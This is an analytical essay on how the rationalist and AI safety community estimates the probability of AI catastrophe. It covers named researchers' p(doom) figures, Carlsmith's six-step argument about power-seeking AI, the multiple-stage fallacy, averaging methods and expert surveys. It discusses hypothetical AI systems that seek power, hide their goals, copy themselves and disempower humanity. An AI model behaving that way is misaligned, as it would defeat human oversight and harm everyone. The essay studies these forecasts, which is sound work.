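# Epistemic humility in the rationalist and AI safety movement, and the calibration of its forecasts of catastrophe

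## The movement, its ideal of humility and the complaint against it

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who try to reason better, often by putting explicit probabilities on their beliefs. It grew around LessWrong, a discussion site that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, and a handful of related blogs. The AI safety movement is bigger and includes the researchers, organisations and campaigners who work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. The two overlap a good deal, largely because of Yudkowsky. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building AI smarter than people. Many early members of the safety movement first read its arguments in his posts.

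Many people belong to the rationalist community or the AI safety community but not both. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, warns of human extinction, but he came to that view through computer science rather than LessWrong. Some safety researchers hold senior posts in or around AI companies. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic ("alignment" means getting AI systems to act on human goals and values), and Paul Christiano, head of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Protesters from a group called Stop AI, by contrast, have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) finds these protesters easier to believe than researchers who discuss the end of the world in guarded, clinical prose.

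### What the movement asks of its members

Yudkowsky set out the ideal early, in two essays from 2006. In *Twelve Virtues of Rationality* he wrote that to be humble is "to take specific actions in anticipation of your own errors". *The Proper Use of Humility* gives examples. An engineer is sure that a machine will not fail but builds in a fail-safe anyway. A student double-checks the answers on a maths test. Another student doesn't check at all, reasoning that no amount of checking could bring certainty, which Yudkowsky considered less wise. He was harsher on creationists who ask biologists to be humble about evolution, because these creationists doubt only the conclusions they dislike.

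This differs somewhat from the everyday idea of humility, and much of the later quarrel comes from that difference. On Yudkowsky's account, people can be 95% sure of something terrible without being arrogant, as long as they have some way to catch a possible mistake. Someone with the everyday idea of humility considers the 95% confidence itself arrogant.

The habits that go with the ideal are saying how sure you are, betting on it, publishing your errors and changing your mind in public. Members do practise them, at least on forecasts that come due soon. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant AI that succeeds half the time at eight-hour software tasks. He then reported that it hadn't happened. LessWrong's page for the post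 links to a prediction market where readers can bet on whether the post will make the site's top fifty for the year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates forward in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In November the group moved them forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which opened by warning of possible modelling errors and asking readers to correct them.

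All of these examples concern the pace of AI progress. Forecasts of extinction are harder to check, because nobody would be alive to publish a follow-up to a correct one, and an incorrect one without a deadline can never be shown to be wrong.

### A few terms

A credence is how strongly a person believes something, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Calibration is how closely a person's credences match how often the events happen. This person is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain. Epistemic humility, in this vocabulary, means holding beliefs no more firmly than the evidence and one's own reliability allow, so someone with a poor record of predicting rain should lower their estimate to 60%, or carry an umbrella regardless.

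A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Irving (2026) gave his as "about a 50% chance we all die".

People reach such figures in two broad ways. Taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case, as when someone adds up the jobs in a kitchen renovation and gets six weeks. Taking the outside view means forecasting from how similar cases turned out, such as how long the neighbours' kitchens took. For AI, the inside view involves working through how a system might acquire bad goals and escape control. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, takes an outside view when she points out that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. The two views can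 give very different answers, and there is no rule for deciding which past cases AI resembles.

### What the current estimates are estimates of

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (reproduced in Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). He considers the risk from existing models low, so most of his estimate must come from systems nobody has built yet.

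That same week a BBC interviewer put the figure to Hinton. He called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). He was speaking of extinction within ten years, as *Čuveni nobelovac* (Benčić, 2026) confirms. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes other estimates from him: 10% over twenty years and, in April 2024, "more than 50%" with no time frame.

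Christiano's estimates need the most care because he has given several, each on different terms. On a November 2026 podcast, published with a transcript as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the world faced "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" of AIs taking over or disempowering humanity. He put the risk significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead. In a Toronto lecture a week earlier, he had said that building AI by the fastest and easiest route would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover" (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that this estimate was for a takeover within three years and assumed that the companies took no proactive steps.

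Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, estimated the probability of a much broader event. Wennerberg quotes him as giving "maybe 20%" to the possibility that within a year misaligned AI prevents people "from going about life normally". This could mean that they are dead or enslaved, or that they are suffering collateral damage from something like a released bioweapon or a major war.

Shendruk lists Yudkowsky's estimate as above 95%, with no deadline. Bensinger and colleagues, Yudkowsky among them, write that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, makes a similar conditional claim in its title. A person can be nearly certain that superintelligence would cause extinction if built and much less certain that extinction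 will happen, since governments might stop anyone from building it. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left, and that he has stopped saving for retirement.

| Who | Event | Deadline | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | ten years | none stated | above 10% |
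| Hinton, September 2026 | extinction | ten years | none stated | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Irving, October 2026 | everyone dies | none stated | none stated | about 50% |
| Soares, October 2026 | humanity's time runs out | ten years | none stated | above 50% |
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | normal life ends | one year | none stated | maybe 20% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | one year | none stated | nearer 10% than 1% |
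| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | three years | no proactive steps by the companies | about 50% |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2025 | extinction | none stated | someone builds superintelligence with current methods | "the expected outcome" |

The figures are hard to compare as they stand. A 10% chance spread evenly over a decade is about 1% a year, while a 10% chance every year for ten years comes to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. So Hubinger and Christiano, who both say something like "10%", could have very different estimates of the risk. Their estimates could also be close, because a takeover might leave people alive and because neither of them claims that the risk is even from year to year. Christiano's own two figures look erratic in headlines but are consistent once the condition is restored, since a 50% chance over three years is roughly 21% a year, which is "significantly more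 than" 10%.

Shlegeris's 20% needn't conflict with Christiano's 10% either. The end of normal life should be at least as probable as a takeover, because it includes nearly any takeover a person would notice, plus wars and plagues that fall short of one. Shlegeris leaves out harm from AI that works exactly as its users intend, which people often include when they talk about *doom*. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists catastrophic misuse by people and the concentration of power in a few hands alongside loss of control. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that "different people are talking about different things." He separates the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer matter, from visible AI takeover, and both of those from the day everyone is physically dead.

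As people repeat these numbers, they lose track of the events, deadlines and even names attached to them. Within a week of Hubinger's post, Shendruk had changed "within the next decade" to "by 2030". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *“AI教父”辛顿*, credited his figure to Coxon. Wilkins attributed Shlegeris's sentence about being dead or enslaved to Christiano, five days after Wennerberg had quoted it from Shlegeris.

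### Four complaints

People who dislike these numbers dislike them for different reasons, and the reasons don't all fit together.

Some critics accept that the chance of catastrophe can be forecast but think the numbers are too high. Harford cites a project, involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems estimate the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Panels of human experts have also mostly given lower estimates than the individuals in the table. The reply is that a lower estimate is just as open to error as a higher one, and that anyone who gives it must also say which step in the argument for catastrophe fails.

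Others think the numbers mean nothing. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" because nobody has measured anything, and there is no data to put into a formula even if people agreed on one. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. That is a fair description of how the figure reached the public. But anyone who calls the numbers meaningless can't also complain that they are too high, and has to reject the reassuring estimates too. The alternative to a number is usually a word like "could", which commits the speaker to even less. Harford recalls that Tetlock began scoring forecasts because experts were so vague that nobody could hold them to account, though Harford adds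 that to "set a deadline and wait" is a poor plan when the forecast is that everyone will die.

Someone can accept that a probability means something and still ask why these people should be the ones to state it, given their earlier predictions. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's predictions in October 2026. Critics say much the same of Yudkowsky's older forecasts. Mowshowitz writes that "Past predictive failures are not what is important," but if a method has produced bad forecasts, its next forecast deserves less weight. A better reply is that nobody could have lived to see a forecast of extinction come true, so we learn less from a string of failures on that question than from failures on nearer ones, such as what AI would be able to do by a given year.

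The last complaint is that the community may select for agreement. If people who find the argument unconvincing leave or never join, then agreement among those who remain is weak evidence, even if there are many of them. Wennerberg describes a small "rationalist-adjacent" circle whose members few outsiders take seriously, and suspects that some of them find the apocalypse a little thrilling. Members can point to open disagreement, such as Mowshowitz's view that the AI Futures Project is too confident about 2027 and that some people are overreacting. But this is a disagreement about dates and degrees among people who already accept that superintelligence may come soon and may go badly. Hinton's alarm is stronger evidence because he came to it from outside the community. Coxon claims that a filter works in the opposite direction inside the companies, where he says executives and senior researchers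 express more fear in private than to the press.

### The complaint in reverse

People who dismiss the danger are forecasting too. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to a *Fortune* headline in the episode notes of Picture Me Coding's *Are We All Going To Die?* Read as a probability, that is more extreme than any number in the table. LeCun's forecast needs an argument as much as Yudkowsky's does, and that nothing of the kind has ever happened is a weak argument when the technology is new.

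*On AI Doom*, a blog essay, traces much of the dismissal to people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily they can picture it. Its example is 2019, when specialists had been warning for decades that the world was unprepared for a pandemic. How hard a catastrophe is to imagine depends on the person imagining it. The same habit can also make people overestimate a risk, and a community that has spent twenty years picturing the end of the world in detail should expect to find it easy to picture.

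According to 凤凰网, Hinton went further in the BBC interview and called an estimate of only 1% silly. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. If nobody does, then 1% is unproven rather than silly, and 10% is unproven too.

Who bears the burden of proof depends partly on how an estimate of the probability of catastrophe is used. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interview with the AI safety campaigner David Krueger, puts the burden on anyone who wants to give the state large new powers, who must show that catastrophe is "plausible rather than merely imaginable". That is a reasonable demand to make of a law. A company that wants to build the AI system also bears a burden of proof, and must justify an estimate near zero if it offers that estimate as a reason to go ahead.

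## How one person arrives at a probability of doom

People arrive at a p(doom) in one of two ways. Some judge the whole question at once. They read the arguments, imagine how the next few decades might go and settle on the number that feels right. A bet can pin the feeling down. Offer someone a prize if AI causes a catastrophe by 2070, or the same prize if they draw a red ball from a bag of a hundred. If they choose the bag when it holds ten red balls, and the catastrophe when the bag holds only three, their credence lies between 3% and 10%. (They have to imagine being around to collect.)

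Other people break the catastrophe into steps that would all have to happen, give each step a probability and multiply. The rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). If there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, and a 40% chance that the umpires call off a cricket match if it rains, then there is a 20% chance that it rains and they call off the match. The second probability must assume that the first step has happened, so using the chance of a cancellation on an ordinary day would give the wrong answer.

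Someone who makes an overall judgement can draw on everything they know, including things they couldn't put into words, but a critic can dispute only the total. If they instead reach the total through a chain of steps, a critic can point to the step they doubt.

### Six steps to 5%

Joseph Carlsmith wrote out a chain like this while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds AI safety work. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he asked how likely AI systems were to take power from humanity by 2070. He gave each step a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

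| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, makes and carries out plans, and understands how power would help it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
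| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0514). He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future, whether or not everyone dies, so the 5% isn't quite an estimate of extinction.

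Each of the six inputs is also an overall judgement, but on a smaller question. Carlsmith put only 40% on the alignment step, partly because he expected testing to reveal many problems and companies to have strong reasons not to release a system they distrusted. He put 40% on total disempowerment because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of it. He admitted that he hadn't thought very much about the last step. He also said he would add a percentage point or two to the total for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the six steps.

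In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He published no new figures for the separate steps, so a reader can't tell which of them had changed. The rise could have come mostly from the first two steps, which concern the arrival of powerful AI. If those are treated as certain, the other four multiply to 9.9%, about double his original estimate, with no added pessimism about alignment. He later prepared a version less than half as long for an Oxford University Press collection, announced in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which also puts the risk above 10%.

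Carlsmith acknowledged that his estimate was uncertain. His low-end and high-end values for the six steps gave overall probabilities ranging from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also wrote that very specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it. He tried to adjust his probabilities for both points, but nobody can tell how much this changed them.

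### The multiple-stage fallacy

Small changes to the probability of each step make a large difference to the final probability. Six steps at 80% each give a 26% chance of catastrophe, while six at 90% give 53%. Few people could say with confidence whether a step in an argument about the 2060s deserves 80% or 90%.

Yudkowsky thinks that chains usually give probabilities that are too low. His example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage 50%, which multiplies to 1.6%, and announced a 2% chance. Yudkowsky wrote *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* after Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

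Yudkowsky argues that forecasters tend to ignore how much success at one stage should raise their estimate for the next. A candidate who has just won a string of primaries is probably stronger than the one Silver had in mind in August. Even forecasters who know this can adjust too little, because imagining a surprise affects them less than experiencing one. Yudkowsky says they also forget that an outcome can happen without passing through every listed stage. And because people who have read about overconfidence avoid numbers like 95%, anyone who wants to make an event look improbable can keep adding stages.

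Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's chain of estimates for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) "absolutely ridiculous". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities did assume the earlier steps had succeeded, that he had looked for alternative routes and found them much less likely, and that he wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. His request for examples is reasonable. Silver's failure is one case, chosen because it failed, and the same method would have done well on the many outsiders who led an early poll and then lost.

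Carlsmith knew of this objection when he wrote his report and tried to guard against it by rebuilding the argument with three steps instead of six. He gave 65% to the systems being feasible, 35% to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones, and 20% to the resulting systems disempowering people on a catastrophic scale, which multiply to 4.6%. This is close to his six-step estimate, but the agreement is not very reassuring because, as he acknowledged, he already knew that estimate and was trying to keep the two consistent.

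Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2025 comment under *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025), where he complained that Carlsmith had allowed "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI" in his chain of steps. Another commenter pointed out that the 80% was for strong incentives to build a much more narrowly defined kind of system, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. His wider complaint still holds, because if people would build dangerous systems even without strong incentives, that step isn't necessary for a catastrophe and shouldn't reduce the total by a fifth. Carlsmith had conceded this in 2021 when he called his figure a lower bound. But he also wrote that he would feel much less worried if he learned that one of the steps was false, so he can't have thought that the other routes added much.

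### The persuasive story

The opposite mistake is just as well documented. Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* describes an experiment in which 68% of subjects thought it more likely that Ronald Reagan would support unwed mothers and cut money for local governments than that he would support unwed mothers. This can't be right, because if he does both, he does the first. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Details make a story more vivid and so more believable, although each one is another thing that has to be true.

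Someone who hears a story about an AI that hides its goals, copies itself to other computers and then takes over may find the whole convincing and never notice that they doubt one of the parts. Carlsmith makes this case for writing the steps down in reply to his critics, arguing that putting an argument into very few steps, or judging the conclusion directly, "risks hiding conjunctiveness, too".

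Breaking a disaster into required steps can make its estimated probability too low, while listing alternative routes to it can make the estimate too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that a person who names enough separate routes, and slightly overestimates the probability of each, can make almost anything look likely. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one leads to disaster, and ten at 2% each give 18%.

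The estimate therefore depends heavily on which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Soares argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If it needs six things, each with a 90% chance, humanity has a 53% chance of survival and p(doom) is 47%. If each has an 80% chance, p(doom) is 74%. A forecaster who moves the probability of every step towards 50% will get a low p(doom) from Carlsmith's list and a high one from a list like this, from the same evidence about AI.

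### What the reviewers concluded

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report, and Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects twelve of the responses, along with the reviewers' own probabilities. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in past tournaments. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports their median answers as of May 2023.

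The table compares some of these answers. The "product" column shows the probabilities of the six steps multiplied together, and the last column gives the overall probability that each person or group stated.

| | Feasible | Incentives | Hard to align | $1tn damage | Humanity loses power | Catastrophe | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
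| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build these systems and that aligning them would be hard. Combining their figures for the first three steps with his for the rest gives a total of 10%. They were more optimistic about the later steps, especially about whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human control. They considered it far more likely than he did that people would notice the problem and fix it. The disagreement is therefore less about AI than about how well governments and companies respond to a large accident.

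Their 40% for the final step is odd in a different way. This step is about whether permanently losing power would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith calls that largely a question of philosophy, and skill at forecasting elections doesn't give anyone special authority on it. Aschenbrenner gave 50%, because he thought the AI systems' values might be only slightly wrong and could even be better than ours.

The superforecasters' overall answer was five times the product of their medians. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the median of many people's products need not equal the product of their medians. Kokotajlo's overall judgement was 65%, although his own steps came to 44%. His gap is harder to explain this way because he is one person. He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and either trusted his overall judgement more than his estimates for the steps or thought that catastrophe could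 happen without all six.

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" but its estimate "much too low". He gave three probabilities rather than one for each of the six steps: 85% to the technology arriving, 95% to the alignment difficulty and 95% to catastrophe after that, for a total of about 77%. Much of his pessimism came from expecting governments and companies to respond incompetently, even to clear warnings. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, went through the steps before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%, according to the *Alignment Newsletter*. He considered the difference from Carlsmith's 5% tiny compared with the uncertainty. Shah's answer is some evidence that the 5% didn't just reflect Carlsmith's mood, but Shah used the same steps, so any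 fault in them would affect his estimate too.

Thorstad, a philosopher, gave the lowest figure of the twelve, about one in five million. That is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. Nearly all the difference comes from two steps, the difficulty of alignment and the permanent loss of human power.

Thorstad's main doubt concerns "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would all find power useful and so tend to seek it. He accepts that almost any agent, even a toad or a toddler, could achieve more of its goals with more power. But it doesn't follow that the agent will try to take power, let alone from all of humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the leading defences of the idea and argues that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe.

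If Thorstad is right, Carlsmith's 40% for the alignment step lacks adequate support. But a claim can be true even if nobody has argued for it well, and 0.1% is a confident forecast that this one is false. Someone who found the case unproven might say 10%, which would raise Thorstad's total a hundredfold. To defend 0.1%, he needs a reason to think that power-seeking AI is extremely unusual, or a reason to start from a very low number and wait for evidence. Starting low is reasonable for a strange and specific claim, though "AI systems will be hard to align" is less specific than most.

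Carlsmith moved his estimate only a little towards the superforecasters', because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he wasn't sure how far their record on short-term questions carried over to forecasts about 2070. He accepted that he had to move somewhat, since he would have become more confident if their numbers had been higher. He has since joined Anthropic, and in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) he described himself as substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person there.

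### Being uncertain about each step

Carlsmith's calculation uses one number for each step. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Alex Bates, argues that this hides the most important feature of the problem, which is that plausible values for a step can differ by factors of ten or a hundred. Bates entered the essay in a contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for changing its estimates of AI risk. He combined a range of survey answers for each step into a large set of synthetic forecasts. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and he concluded that we are more likely than not to live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

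A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and each step's true probability is equally likely to be 90% or 30%. There are 64 possible combinations. The risk is 53% in the one combination where all six steps are at 90%, and 2% or less in 42 others. A person in this position should think it likely that they live in a low-risk world. Yet the average risk is 4.7%, more than twice the risk in the typical combination, because a few very dangerous combinations raise it.

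So there are two candidates for "the" probability, and Bates chose one near the typical value. He took the geometric mean of the odds in his synthetic forecasts. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. The choice of average matters a lot when the forecasts are far apart. For example, probabilities of 0.1% and 10% have an ordinary average of 5.05%. Their odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 9, which have a geometric mean of about 1 to 95, or a probability of 1.04%.

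In a comment on *Dissolving AI Risk*, Ross, who worked at the FTX Foundation, pointed out that the ordinary average of Bates's results was 9.65%, roughly what the Future Fund already believed. Most of the apparent good news came from Bates's choice of a different kind of average.

Ross asked readers to imagine a bet whose chance of success is either 1% or 49%, with no way to tell which. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The ordinary average of the two chances is 25%, which gives an expected gain of $5, so the bet is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9% and an expected loss of about $11. Someone who faced many such bets would win a quarter of them and make money, so 25% is the right number to act on.

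Ross agreed that geometric averaging can be reasonable for pooling several people's forecasts. It is hard to decide whether Bates was doing that. His data came from a survey, which suggests he was. But he treated the results as a spread of worlds we might live in, some safe and some dangerous, and the ordinary average is the correct way to combine probabilities across possible worlds.

The reviews of Carlsmith's report show how much the choice of average can matter. The twelve overall estimates have an ordinary average of about 17%, a median of about 3% and a geometric mean of odds of about 1.3% (taking "more than 77%" as 77% and "less than 0.001%" as 0.001%). Leaving out Thorstad raises the ordinary average only to 18%, but raises the geometric mean to 3.4%. A few very worried reviewers dominate the ordinary average, while a single very unworried one can cut the geometric mean by more than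 half.

Bates replied that he had no principled reason to prefer his rule, and that the argument about averages did not address his point. An average can be a poor basis for a decision, since the average number of legs per person is about 1.97 but almost everyone has two. He thought that if the world is probably safe but possibly very dangerous, funders should spend more on finding out which it is.

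Ross answered this too. One can describe a procedure with a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball as a single 10% risk, or as an even chance of facing a 1% risk or a 19% risk, and a pair of urns can be set up to fit either description. Saying that we "probably live in a low-risk world" therefore tells us little until someone specifies what makes one world riskier than another, and whether anyone can change it. If alignment is either easy or hard as a matter of engineering, Bates is right to advise finding out which. If the two worlds differ only in how people will behave, funders should try to change that behaviour.

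Bates's calculation also varies the probabilities of the steps but keeps the steps themselves fixed. Uncertainty about a step's probability can lower the typical result, but doubt about whether all the steps are necessary should raise it.

### Why the estimates spread so widely

AI experts surveyed on the chance of human extinction within five years gave answers ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The blogger titotal tries to explain such gaps in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* and concludes that the numbers are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on such estimates.

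Some of the spread in estimates comes from people having to make numbers up. Someone who has no idea of Tanzania's population can still be fairly sure that it is between ten thousand and a billion, a 100,000-fold range, but there is no similar lower bound for the probability of extinction.

Data helps less than one might hope. titotal gives the example of terrorism, where researchers have recorded over 13,000 attacks and found a regular relationship between an attack's death toll and its frequency. Extending that trend to an attack that kills everyone gives a chance of 3 in a billion over fifty years. But the data covers only three orders of magnitude, and the trend would have to hold for seven more. A slight downward bend would make the estimate a thousand times smaller. AI has no comparable record, and any such record would describe today's systems rather than the ones people fear.

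The wording of a question can affect a person's answer more than their knowledge does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked American college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. When it gave them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. Titotal suspects that the examples lowered the answers, but acknowledges that asking for percentages may raise them, since people rarely use percentages for chances below 1%.

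titotal describes a "humility bias" that bears on the rationalist ideal. A man called Ed is asked whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next fifty years. He knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%, some 700 times lower. Ed has confused not knowing much about an event with the event being fairly likely. Yudkowsky's complaint about multiplying chains of probabilities concerns the same reluctance to give extreme numbers. That reluctance raises Ed's estimate here because he is making a single judgement about a rare event, but it would lower his estimate of a likely event if he multiplied the probabilities of six steps.

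Chains also widen the spread of estimates, because multiplying the steps multiplies their errors. If each of six estimates is twice as high as it should be, the product is 64 times too high. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but when many independent errors multiply, the results tend to follow a lognormal distribution, in which values commonly differ by factors of ten or more. Titotal doesn't conclude that people should stop using chains. Silver was wrong about Trump, but ignoring the hurdles ahead would have led a forecaster to overrate Herman Cain, who briefly led the Republican polls in 2011.

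*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies the optimiser's curse to rankings of risks. If someone estimates many risks with large random errors and then picks out the highest estimate, that estimate is probably too high. This is a reason to lower it, and to lower it further the less anyone knows about the risk. How far to lower it depends on how large one thinks the errors are, which is also a guess.

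Ordinary biases push estimates in both directions. People may underestimate the risk because they avoid thinking about a frightening possibility or assume that the future will resemble the present. Safety researchers may overestimate it because they like to believe that they are saving humanity rather than fixing software.

Any of these errors can spread from one person to others. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who is asked about a new danger and says 5%, more or less at random. Others start from that figure when they make their own estimates, and newcomers see that all the clever people are saying about 5%. If the first person had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead. To counter this, titotal recommends wider surveys that include people outside the group where the number began.

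## How surveys and tournaments produce estimates of the risk

Several organisations have collected estimates from people outside the small circle that titotal worried about. Some have surveyed thousands of AI researchers. Others have had skilled forecasters debate specialists for months or, more recently, have asked AI systems for estimates. Asking many people reduces the influence of any one person's mood and choice of friends, but it can't supply knowledge that none of them has.

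### Asking AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The first three had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The latest, with 1,580 respondents, was run in December 2024 but not published until 2026, a long delay in this field. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' views in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

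People usually quote the 2023 survey, for which Grace's team wrote to everyone they could find who had published at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and paid respondents $50. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 18,459 working email addresses and a response rate of 15%.

Nearly all respondents answered two questions about disaster. The first was how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be, with "extremely bad", such as human extinction, as the worst option. The second was the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents got a version of this question limited to the next hundred years, and some got one limited to disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2025 defence of the survey's methods,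 gives a median of 5% for three of these four questions and 10% for the other.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, also reports a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, along with 20% for an extremely good one. In 2023 the average answer to the unrestricted question was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures, so the 5% median does not mean that most researchers cluster around 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

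Newspapers reported the result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. They misread it, because the question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Grace accepts that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, but she suspects the share is low because some respondents wrote in to describe other disasters.

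### How far the answers move

Grace and her colleagues also asked when AI would overtake people, and worded the question in two ways. Some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. The second date is 69 years later than the first, but it shouldn't be later at all, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

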